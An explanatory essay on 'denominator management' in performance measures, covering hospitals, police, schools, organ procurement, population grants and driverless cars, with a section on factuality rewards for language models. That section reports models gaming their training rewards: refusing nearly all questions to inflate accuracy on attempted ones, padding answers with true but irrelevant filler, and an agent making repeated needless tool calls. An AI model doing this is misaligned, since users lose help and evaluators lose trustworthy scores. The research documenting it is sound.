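The Scottish data began when the payments did, so they don't show what the denominators were before. A study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former service members, had data from before and after the change.

In 2003 the Department of Veterans Affairs made executives' pay depend in part on whether patients stayed in treatment for drug and alcohol problems. The measure applied to patients entering specialist hospital, residential or outpatient treatment, but not to those receiving opioid substitution (Substance Use Disorder QUERI, *Frequently Asked Questions About Continuity of Care in Substance Use Disorder Treatment*, 2007). The numerator was the number of patients still in care after 90 days. The department reported that scores rose from below 30% in the 2003 financial year to 43.9% in 2007, when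 the standard for exceeding expectations was 42%.

A rise of that size could come from better care or from a smaller denominator, although the denominator would have had to shrink by about a third if no extra patients were retained. Patients entered the denominator only after a certain amount of early contact with a programme, so the way a clinic scheduled its first appointments could affect who counted.

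Harris, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Are Improvements in Measured Performance Driven by Better Treatment or "Denominator Management"?*, tested this with 40 quarters of data, from 2000 to 2009, on all the department's facilities. They followed two ratios:

- measured performance, which is patients retained divided by patients who qualified for the measure
- denominator prevalence, which is patients who qualified divided by all patients in contact with a treatment programme

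The second ratio, the share of patients who qualify, helps distinguish better care from management of the denominator, because only a clinic managing its denominator has a reason to let that share fall. Harris and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a change and tests whether the level or slope differs afterwards.

Measured performance improved over the period. The share of patients who qualified was already falling before 2003, and it fell faster once pay depended on the measure (p = 0.02; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 50). The share fell most steeply at facilities where it had started highest.

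This is good evidence that the denominator shrank, but weaker evidence of why. Clinics may have started to send mild cases elsewhere for good medical reasons, and facilities with unusually high shares would tend to move back towards the average anyway. Harris and colleagues therefore recommend "shadow measures", which track the denominator alongside the score. The department already had the records for such a measure and needed only to divide the number of qualifying patients by a total that the clinics had less reason to manipulate.

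A shadow measure of this kind works only if the larger group is complete. Suppose one clinic screens carefully, finds 300 people with a drinking problem and treats 180 of them. Another screens badly, finds 150 and treats 120. The second clinic scores 80% and the first 60%, even though the second helps fewer people. The patients it missed are in no record, so only an independent search can find them.

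### Crimes that never enter the count

English police forces had the same opportunity. A detection rate is the number of crimes police solve divided by the number they record. If an officer writes off an unpromising allegation as "no crime", the detection rate goes up and recorded crime goes down, which also counts as success.

In 2013 the Independent Police Complaints Commission, which then investigated police misconduct in England and Wales, reported on a specialist sexual-offences unit in Southwark, London. In 2008 and 2009 the unit had encouraged officers to take retraction statements from people who reported rape if the officers thought the person might later withdraw the allegation or the case would not meet the standard for prosecution. More reports were then classed as "no crime", and the unit's detection rate rose. One of the women had accused a man who later murdered his two children.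 The commission blamed the practice on pressure to meet targets.

*Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), a report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, compared the crimes the public had reported with those the 43 forces of England and Wales had recorded. Inspectors estimated that police failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded crime and found that 664 were wrong.

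These figures measure how incomplete the denominator was, but not how much of the gap was deliberate. The inspectorate mostly blamed poor knowledge of the rules, heavy workloads and weak supervision, although it also found pressure from targets. But a parliamentary committee that took evidence from serving and former officers in the same year concluded that numerical targets had given the police an incentive to misrecord crime. Southwark is the clearer case of gaming because investigators could trace the unit's practice to its detection rate.

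Correcting a denominator can make performance look worse. Police forces recorded crime much more fully after the inspection, and the share of recorded crimes that led to a charge fell from about 16% in the year to March 2015 to about 7% five years later. The Home Office listed better recording among the reasons. Some of the decline was real, but some occurred because officers recorded crimes they had previously ignored. If a chief constable's bonus had depended on this share, better recording would have reduced the bonus.

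### Pupils and trainees

Schools in the United States have been judged by the share of tested pupils who pass, and they have some control over who takes the test. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, studied Texas in the 1990s, where schools could exempt some pupils, including many in special education. They compared changes in exemption rates across groups of pupils as the incentives changed, and found what they called a moderate degree of strategic behaviour.

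Discipline was another way to remove pupils. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio (2006) used records from Florida school districts covering 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two pupils for the same event. Comparing two pupils within one incident removes most differences in what they did. Schools always gave longer suspensions to the pupil with the weaker test scores, but the gap grew substantially around the time of the test, and only in the year groups that sat it. This makes other explanations, such as teachers being more irritable in the spring, harder to support, because the gap should then have grown in the untested year groups too.

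Pupils can also be removed from the count permanently. In 2003 state auditors examined 16 Houston secondary schools and found that more than half of about 5,500 leavers should have been recorded as dropouts but were not. Houston published a dropout rate, so the false codes kept dropouts out of the numerator. In a graduation rate, coding a dropout as a transfer removes the pupil from the denominator instead. Federal rules issued in 2008 blocked the easiest way to do this by requiring written proof that a pupil had enrolled elsewhere before a school could remove the pupil from its graduating cohort.

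Job-training agencies could raise their scores without removing anyone from the denominator, by choosing when to count each trainee. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal programme for people on low incomes, an agency's score was the share of its trainees who had a job when it formally closed their cases. Trainees entered the denominator only on that date, and the agency could delay it for up to 90 days after the training ended.

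An agency's best policy was to close a case as soon as the trainee had a job and otherwise to wait, since the trainee might find one within the 90 days. A trainee still unemployed at the end had to count as a failure, but the agency had some choice over which year the failure fell in. Awards depended on meeting a standard for the year. An agency that was comfortably above the standard, or too far below to reach it, could therefore record failures in June, when the year ended, without affecting its award, and have fewer left to count in the next year.

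Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested for this pattern with data from a national study of the programme that covered 16 agencies. They found that agencies timed their closures to increase their awards. They also found signs that this made the training less effective, presumably because staff time went into managing the caseload, which suggests that the gaming did more than change the reported figures.

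### Taking the denominator away

In the United States, each region has one organ procurement organization, a non-profit that recovers organs from people who have died. Medicare can end an organization's contract for poor performance, and for years it judged performance partly by the number of donors divided by the number of "eligible deaths". The organizations reported the eligible deaths themselves. They interpreted the medical criteria for eligibility differently, which made their rates hard to compare and made it hard for Medicare to carry out its threat to end contracts.

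In a rule issued in late 2020, CMS replaced the self-reported count with one drawn from death records. The new denominator is the number of people aged 75 or under who died in the region's hospitals from causes consistent with donation. Doctors and coroners certify these deaths, so an organization can't improve its rate by deciding that a patient was unsuitable. A second measure divides the number of organs transplanted by the same count of deaths. Organizations below the median on either measure could lose their regions, and the first such decisions were planned for 2026.

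The trade association for organ procurement organizations objected that death certificates, the source of the new denominator, do not show whether a patient was on a ventilator, which donation usually requires. The denominator therefore includes many people who could never have been donors. This criticism is fair. The new count measures potential donors less accurately than the old one, but the organizations being judged controlled the old count and largely cannot influence the new one. If the share of impossible donors is similar everywhere, the ranking still holds. If the share varies, some organizations will look worse than they are.

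Deceased donors rose from about 12,600 in 2020 to nearly 17,000 in 2024. The rule can't explain all of this increase, because the number had already been rising for about a decade and surgeons were also learning to use organs from donors they would once have turned down. No region kept the old measure for comparison, so nobody can say how much the new one added.

The reform left a way to inflate the numerator. A person normally counted as a donor only if at least one organ went to a patient, but under a 2004 law, a person whose pancreas was recovered for research on islet cells, which make insulin, also counted. After the rule came out, recoveries of pancreases for research rose steeply. The Senate Finance Committee began asking questions, and in January 2024 CMS told the organizations that a pancreas would count only if it was actually used for islet-cell research.

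## Claims and attempted questions as the denominator in language models

Language models have more control over their denominators than most hospitals or police forces. They write the claims that a scorer counts, and they choose which questions to answer. For long answers, factual precision is S ÷ T, where S is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. For short questions with one right answer, researchers often report

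accuracy on attempted questions = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers)

When a model's score is its correct answers divided by the questions it attempted, a refusal such as "I don't know" adds to neither number. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all the questions correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9%. But GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and Sonnet declined 35%, so Sonnet scored higher on attempted questions, by 44.5% to 38.0%.

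Machine translation researchers encountered the problem of short outputs two decades earlier. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed scoring a translation by the share of its words and phrases that also occur in human translations of the same text. Under that rule alone, the two-word output "of the" gets a perfect score for a sentence that human translators translated in 16 to 18 words. The researchers therefore multiplied the score by a brevity penalty, e^(1 − r/c), whenever the output's length c was at most the reference length r. For 2 words against 16, the penalty is e^(−7), or about 0.001. They also limited the credit for repeating a word, so "the" repeated seven times scored 2/7 instead of 7/7.

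Both safeguards rely on human translations of roughly the right length. A request for a biography has no such reference text. Because factual precision is a ratio, a model trained on it could then raise its score in two ways. It may drop its riskier claims, and so say less, or it may add safe ones, whether or not anyone asked for them.

### Saying less

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward even stricter than precision. It gave a long answer 1 if every claim was supported and 0 otherwise, then subtracted small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims earns the point 59% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims earns it only 12% of the time.

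The table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were supported.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| Open questions on many topics | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% | 20.3 → 10.8 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% | 7.1 → 4.2 |

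The model made far fewer errors but also produced about 40% to 50% fewer supported facts. It learned to refuse about 30% of the biographies outright, because the scoring counted a refusal with no claims as fully accurate. Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with S ÷ T made little difference.

However, a shorter answer can still be better. In another version of the training, the model had to summarize its reasoning, and the reward covered the summary. Its biographies then averaged 8.0 claims, half as many as before, but 75.7% were supported, so the number of supported claims rose from 4.8 to 6.1.

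Preference optimization can also teach a model to be brief instead of accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built training pairs from a more precise and a less precise answer to the same prompt. The more precise answer is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%.

### Padding with safe claims

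For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues measured precision as S ÷ (T + 1), where S is the number of true claims and T is the total number of claims. This favours longer answers when plain precision, S ÷ T, is equal. An answer with a single claim, which is true, scores 1/2, while an answer with 45 true claims out of 50 scores 45/51, or 0.88. Plain precision would reverse the ranking, scoring them 1 and 0.9.

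With this formula, another claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds S ÷ (T + 1). After one true claim, any statement that is more likely true than not is worth adding. After 45 out of 50, a new claim needs a chance of support above 88%, which general statements about an easy subject can meet. Padding the answer with 50 claims that are certain to be supported would raise the score from 45/51 = 0.88 to 95/101 = 0.94.

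Early in the project, for example, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues tried adding two terms to the reward. The detail term, λ log(1 + S), grows with the number of supported claims, S. The relevance term is a bonus for an answer that a judge model preferred to the original model's answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of reward terms and averaged the results over six tests. The win rate is how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

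| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

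Training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and increased the number of supported claims, but the judge preferred the answers less often. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures again but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding the relevance bonus lowered precision by 1.6 points but raised the win rate above 50%, and they chose that version as their main model.

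The added 1 probably helps explain why the model wrote more instead of less. But the ablation has no run with plain S ÷ T, so it cannot isolate the effect of the 1.

Padding can also stay on topic. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could reach perfect precision by repeating ten times that Biden is a human. They found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily exceeded 80% precision without conveying any substantial knowledge. Their method counts at most one of two claims when one implies the other, and gives more weight to claims that would surprise someone who already knows the obvious facts. This also limits the gain from splitting one fact into several. The method needs a separate relevance check to catch off-topic material such as facts about immigration law, which are neither obvious nor repetitive.

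### Filler claims on a common test

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues' method, which the 2026 paper calls FactGRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the results on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. They reproduced almost none of the published improvement. The only significant gain, apart from an artefact of very short answers, was 0.017 on one measure.

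A *filler claim* is true and supported but does not help to answer the question. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. In one case, a model said it had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. It earned no relevance bonus, but that bonus is at most 0.1, so missing it made little difference.

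This establishes that the reward pays for filler, but not that training on it produced more. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, which is at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers. Filtering out irrelevant claims gives a mixed picture too:

| Precision before → after filtering | Untrained model | FactGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.351 → 0.283 | 0.342 → 0.301 |
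| General factual questions | 0.618 → 0.491 | 0.624 → 0.471 |

Filtering lowered scores by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions for all the methods that wrote long answers. FactGRPO lost less than the untrained model on biographies and more on general questions. These losses are upper bounds because the automatic filter often removed claims wrongly. Two people checked 300 claims and found that the filter was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

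The denominator is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran the claim extractor twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

Their negative results should not count too heavily against the original methods. They tested one 8-billion-parameter model, trained each method once, and updated only a small set of added parameters. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original number. A longer run might reproduce the published gains, but it would also give the model more time to learn to add filler.

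### Questions that drop out of the count

A model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by declining those it would probably get wrong, much as a British medical practice could exclude patients who had missed a target. The counts below are calculated from Amatya and colleagues' results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. FLAME is a preference-optimization method that ranks answers by S ÷ T, and FAITH is a reinforcement learning method.

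| Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 188 | 34 | 154 | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 149 | 32 | 117 | 21.5% | 3.2% |
| FactGRPO | 586 | 52 | 534 | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| FAITH | 1,000 | 49 | 951 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

FLAME improved accuracy on attempted questions because the model gave 37 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer correct ones. Calling this gaming would be too harsh, since anyone who minds a wrong answer even a tenth as much as they value a correct one should prefer the resulting model. FactGRPO instead produced 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones. Neither accuracy figure alone shows the changes in both correct and wrong answers.

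KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method in the same comparison, is a clearer case of a misleading score. Its developers reported that accuracy on SimpleQA, excluding refusals, rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 questions and found a similar rise, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and correct answers fell from nine to two. The model attempted only 35 questions, so one fewer correct answer would have halved its score.

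KnowRL's reward gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. An attempt with a chance p of being correct scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. In a fifth, which began with supervised training and used a low learning rate, it refused only 0.2% of the time, so the starting point and the speed of training also affect whether the model learns to refuse.

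Answers with no claims cause a similar problem for factual precision, since 0 ÷ 0 has no value. FAITH's training data consisted of short answers, and its model replied to general factual questions with about one word. Its precision was 0.101 if answers without claims scored zero and 0.781 if they were excluded, compared with 0.618 for the untrained model. Whether FAITH appears to improve precision or reduce it therefore depends on the scoring convention. FAITH's two scores imply that only about 32 of its 248 answers contained any claim.

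### Charging for wrong answers

One response is to combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. The *F-score* is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller number. With C correct answers, A attempts and Q questions, it simplifies to

F-score = 2C ÷ (Q + A)

Another attempt with a chance p of success adds 2p on average to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 0.3 gains on average from any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right.

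Wei and colleagues recognized that the F-score encourages guessing and suggested a fixed penalty instead. A correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −p. The final score is the total divided by the number of questions, which the model cannot change. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds p ÷ (1 + p), which is 90% for a penalty of 9.

But the penalty has to suit the model. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model under different penalties. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, the model kept answering and declined mainly the problems it had often failed before. At a 90% threshold, it declined at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight tries. At a much lower penalty, the model hardly declined anything, but its accuracy on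 attempted problems still rose from 0.71 to 0.79 in one run, so a rise in this ratio can reflect real learning.

A common scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model is more than 50% likely to be correct. *TIAR* (2026) replaces the zero with 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed. Refusing then earns +1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right. The break-even point is still 50%, because an attempt has an expected reward of 2p − 1, but the difference in expected reward between answering and refusing doubles. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with another approach, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate selector to decide whether to show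 each answer.

### Setting a target number of claims

Designers have tried to give long answers a standard of comparison like the one reference translations supplied. Wang and colleagues added a score equal to the number of claims in an answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. The model wrote more claims late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three of their long-answer tests, as one would expect from a score that counts false claims as well as true ones. They also tried rewarding answers that a judge rated more informative than the original's. This did not raise the number of claims, probably because the original's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones.

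*F1@K* counts only supported claims. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall against a target of K facts (S ÷ K, at most 1), which *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* calculates for each answer and then averages. As long as S is no more than K, it simplifies to

F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + K)

F1@K has the same form as the F-score for short questions and creates the same incentive to guess. Suppose K is 20 and an answer has 10 supported claims out of 25. Its F1@K is 20/45 = 0.44, so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 22% chance of being supported. Under plain precision, the chance would have to be more than 40%. Once the answer has 20 supported claims, recall stops rising and the threshold returns to the answer's precision. Filler still counts towards K unless someone removes it.

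The results depend heavily on K. Researchers often set it to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so it depends partly on the models being scored. Amatya and colleagues found that raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's score on biographies from 0.442 to 0.331, with no change in its answers. FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared when they included its own answers when calculating K. Chen and colleagues declined to use such a constant for a similar reason and reported the number of supported claims directly.

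The best evidence for F1@K as a training signal comes from FactAlign, another of the five methods, which uses a K of 100. In a paired comparison by Amatya and colleagues, its released model made about as many claims as the original model (45 versus 46), but supported claims rose by 6% and unsupported ones fell by 19%. When they did their own retraining without the general data that FactAlign's developers had mixed in, the score got worse, so F1@K was not enough by itself.

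### Fixed rubrics and the FORK reward

A rubric lists in advance what a good answer to a particular question should contain. The usual reward is the share of items that the answer covers, with more important items weighted more heavily:

rubric coverage = weight of the items covered ÷ weight of all the items

The model cannot change this denominator, so leaving things out never helps, but the reward doesn't penalize extra text either. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes a chemistry agent trained with a similar reward, the share of necessary tool calls that it made. The agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed. About half of its calls were repeats, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without giving an answer. Adding a precision term reduced the number of calls to about 3.1. The designers could do this because they knew how many calls each question needed,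 whereas nobody knows how many facts a biography needs.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same fault in written answers and proposed a reward called FORK. It begins by splitting an answer into sentences. Each rubric item carries one credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, so four sentences making the same point get a quarter each. A grader model sets a threshold, and a sentence counts as necessary if its credits from all the items reach it. The grader separately checks whether each sentence is correct. Then

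precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct ÷ all sentences

FORK combines this precision, P, with rubric coverage, R, as

(1 + β²)PR ÷ (β²P + R)

When β is 1, this is the harmonic mean, and a larger β gives more weight to coverage. A simple average worked less well in the experiments because high precision could make up for poor coverage.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical prompts. The win rates come from comparisons with the original model by GPT-5.4.

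| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

After training on coverage alone, the model answered a question about coughs and allergies, signed off, and then started the answer again several times. Training with FORK lowered coverage by about 3 points but made the answers much shorter and more precise. With β at 1.25, FORK matched the coverage reward's 35.8% coverage, and precision was 49.0%. On HealthBench, an outside medical test, the win rate was 74.1% with FORK and 7.1% with coverage alone. The coverage reward did less damage on science questions, where FORK's advantage was smaller, at 61.5% against 38.6%.

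The precision formula adds less than the win rates suggest. Rewarding the grader's overall preference produced almost as high a win rate, so FORK's main advantage over that simpler method is better coverage. A version of FORK that just asked the grader which sentences were necessary had a win rate of 44.0%, well below the full method. But with different instructions to the judge, the two were nearly equal, at 84.6% and 84.8%.

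FORK also brings back a denominator the model controls, because the model decides how many sentences to write. The model could put an unnecessary remark in a necessary sentence, just as a model scored per reasoning step could merge its steps. In one comparison, using the simpler test of necessity, Ryu and colleagues split answers at line breaks instead of sentences. The model's answers were about a third longer and its win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%, as one would expect if larger units leave more room for padding.

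## Time, distance, population and compute as denominators

Crashes per mile and infections per day are rates per unit of exposure, the time, distance or population over which events could have occurred. Such a rate is fair if the scored party cannot control the exposure and every unit of it is equally risky. Suppose there are several types of exposure, such as motorway miles and city miles. If w is each type's share of the total and r is its risk per unit, the overall rate is

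rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Safer conduct lowers the risk of each kind of exposure, but a party that can change each kind's share of the total can change the rate without making anything safer. The shares make no difference when all the risks are equal, and they do little harm when every party has the same shares. The rate is misleading when the risks differ and the scored party chooses the shares.

### Infections per catheter-day

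A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder, and the risk of infection grows the longer it stays in. Hospitals usually report infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. This denominator leaves out patients without catheters because they can't get a catheter infection, but the hospital decides who gets a catheter and for how long. Patel, Advani and colleagues (2023) report in *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals* that up to half of the patients who get a catheter in hospital may have no appropriate reason for it. They recommend avoiding unnecessary catheters and removing catheters early as the main ways to prevent infection.

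Suppose a hospital provides 10,000 patient-days of care, including 2,000 necessary catheter-days with 6 infections per 1,000 and 2,000 unnecessary catheter-days with 2 infections per 1,000.

| Practice | Catheter-days | Infections | Per 1,000 catheter-days | Per 10,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4,000 | 16 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Remove 1,500 unnecessary days | 2,500 | 13 | 5.2 | 13 |
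| Add 1,500 unnecessary days | 5,500 | 19 | 3.5 | 19 |

Removing unnecessary catheters would prevent three infections but raise the hospital's infection rate by 30%, so the hospital would get a worse score for doing what the designer wanted. It could lower the rate by 14% by padding the denominator with more unnecessary catheters, even though this would cause three more infections.

The example assumes that unnecessary catheters carry less risk. Sanjay Saint, a doctor who studies these infections, explained in The Hospitalist (2012) that the patients who still have catheters after a successful campaign are sicker and so more likely to become infected.

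Wright, Kharasch and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, measured infection rates in a group of hospitals trying to reduce catheter use. The share of patient-days with a catheter fell from 0.36 to 0.28. Infections fell from 28.2 to 23.2 per 10,000 patient-days, but rose from 7.79 to 8.28 per 1,000 catheter-days.

These figures imply that, for every 10,000 patient-days, the hospitals avoided 800 catheter-days and 5 infections, or 6.25 infections per 1,000 avoided catheter-days. That is below the original average of 7.79, as Saint's explanation predicts. The 6% rise in the rate per catheter-day could easily have been chance (p = 0.47). The firmer finding is that infections fell significantly per patient-day (p = 0.02) but not per catheter-day. A before-and-after study can't establish that the campaign caused the fall, but both rates use the same infections,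 so the disagreement comes entirely from the denominators.

Infection rates tended to rise in individual nursing units that cut catheter use. Part of that association may come from how the two figures are calculated. Catheter-days are the numerator of the usage figure and the denominator of the infection rate, so an error in counting them would push the two in opposite directions.

### Adjusting for how often hospitals use catheters

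Saint recommended dividing by patient-days for quality improvement, and Patel and colleagues say that this may work better where catheter use has fallen sharply. The two rates are linked:

infections per patient-day = infections per catheter-day × catheter-days per patient-day

A hospital can improve its rate per patient-day through better catheter care or by using fewer catheters. But a hospital with many surgical patients has good reason to use more catheters, so it may look worse than it is.

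*The case for a population standardized infection ratio (SIR)* (Fakih, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that allows for this. The standard ratio divides actual infections by the number predicted for the catheter-days a hospital used. The population ratio divides them by the number predicted for the catheter-days expected at a hospital of that kind. Suppose the hospital in the table is predicted to use 4,000 catheter-days and have 4 infections per 1,000. After it removes the unnecessary catheters, its standard ratio is 13/10 = 1.30, which looks bad, but its population ratio is 13/16 = 0.81.

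In 84 hospitals that had 10% fewer urinary catheter-days than predicted, the ratio was 0.84 by the standard method and 0.76 by the population method. The hospitals had about 135 fewer infections than the standard method predicted, and about 204 fewer than the population method predicted. Use of central lines, which are tubes into large veins, was 2% above prediction, and the ratio was slightly higher by the population method (0.78) than by the standard method (0.76).

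Another proposal, in *Beyond Infection* (2016), is to use the share of patient-days with a catheter as a performance measure in its own right, which would also reflect harms other than infection. Patel and colleagues report that patients with catheters are five times as likely to have a non-infectious complication, such as an injury, as an infectious one. They recommend using several measures together. For example, a low infection ratio combined with heavy catheter use may mean that a hospital is putting catheters in low-risk patients.

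These measures still have gaps. An infection linked to an external collection device does not count as a catheter infection, so a hospital that switches devices can improve its score even if patients still get infected. Donnelly, Wood and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effect of Time of Daily Data Collection* that the rules tell hospitals to count catheters at the same time each day but don't specify the time. A hospital could choose the hour when most patients have one. The old rate, infections per catheter-day, also remains in use. Cal Hospital Compare (2026) lists it among the nationally recognized measures, along with the standard infection ratio and a ratio of actual to predicted catheter use.

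### Residents who exist only on paper

Governments use population counts to calculate rates and to share out money, and sometimes the party that benefits keeps the count. In Spain, the central government pays municipalities a grant for each resident. Until 1998 it used census figures, which its own statistical office collected. It then switched to registers that the municipalities maintain, partly because local governments complained that the census was out of date.

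The amount per resident rises when a town passes 5,000, 20,000 or 50,000 people, and the higher amount applies to everyone in the town. In 2005 a town received €96 per resident if it had up to 5,000 residents, and €113 if it had slightly more. A town of 4,950 could gain about €90,000 a year by adding 51 names, or more than €1,700 for each extra name.

Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé (2017), in *‘Ghost citizens’*, looked for signs of inflated population registers in the sizes of Spanish municipalities. If nobody manipulates the registers, the number of towns of each size should change smoothly around the threshold of 5,000 residents. Instead, about 10% of the towns expected just below the threshold were missing, and there were too many just above it. Foremny and colleagues estimate that towns near the threshold added about 60 residents on average, and up to 1,000 in extreme cases. Extrapolating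 to all municipalities, they estimate the cost at around €40 million a year.

If real growth had carried the towns over the thresholds, the pattern would also have appeared in the census, but it did not. It also almost disappeared after 2005, when the statistical office tightened its checks and began requiring immigrants from outside the EU to renew their registration every two years. Many of the extra residents had probably once lived in the towns, since immigrants who leave Spain seldom tell the town hall and municipalities have little reason to look for them. Other cases involved fraud. In Santa Cruz de Tenerife, auditors found nearly 15,000 ghost residents, about 7% of the population, some with false identity documents.

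Population multiplies the grant here, so the towns wanted a high population count. The same register would also make a town look better on any measure that divides harm by population. If 7% of registered residents do not exist, the number of crimes per registered resident is 7% lower than the number per actual resident.

Better checks don't remove the incentive. In Belgium, which has a similar grant, De Witte and Geys found no over-reporting, but population and housing grew faster in towns approaching a threshold. Giving the count to a higher authority can also fail, as Litschig found in Brazil, where the central government had inflated the populations of municipalities run by its political allies. Foremny and colleagues discuss both studies and conclude that Spain mainly needed a more capable statistical office.

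### Miles driven by automated cars

Companies that test automated cars in California used to report disengagements, the occasions when the automated mode is switched off. Observers compared companies by dividing disengagements by miles driven, but the companies chose where to drive. Suppose a car has 20 disengagements in 10,000 miles of city traffic, a rate of 2 per 1,000 miles. If the company adds 90,000 miles on quiet roads, with 9 more disengagements, the rate falls to 0.29 even though the car hasn't improved.

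A company could also lower the numerator, the number of disengagements, by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules (Reuters, *California adopts new rules*, 2026) that dropped the requirement to file disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explained that the reports had not provided meaningful safety insights, partly because they covered any deactivation, even a precautionary one. In its earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, it also objected that too many reports covered routine events. Both objections concern the numerator, the number of disengagements, and would apply even if every company drove the same miles.

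The replacements for disengagements include system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also report more of their collisions and the miles they drive. These events are more closely related to safety than disengagements were, but total mileage does not measure how difficult the miles were.

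Newer comparisons of crash rates try to account for that. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have compared its crash rate with that of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. To see why this helps, suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on city streets, and a driverless fleet has 10% fewer on each (0.9 and 3.6).

| Fleet's mix of miles | Fleet's crashes per million miles | Human crashes on the same mix | Fleet ÷ human |
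|---|---|---|---|
| Half freeway, half city | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| All city | 3.60 | 4.00 | 0.90 |

If the fleet stops driving on freeways, its raw crash rate rises by 60%, even though it drives no worse than before. The adjusted ratio stays the same.

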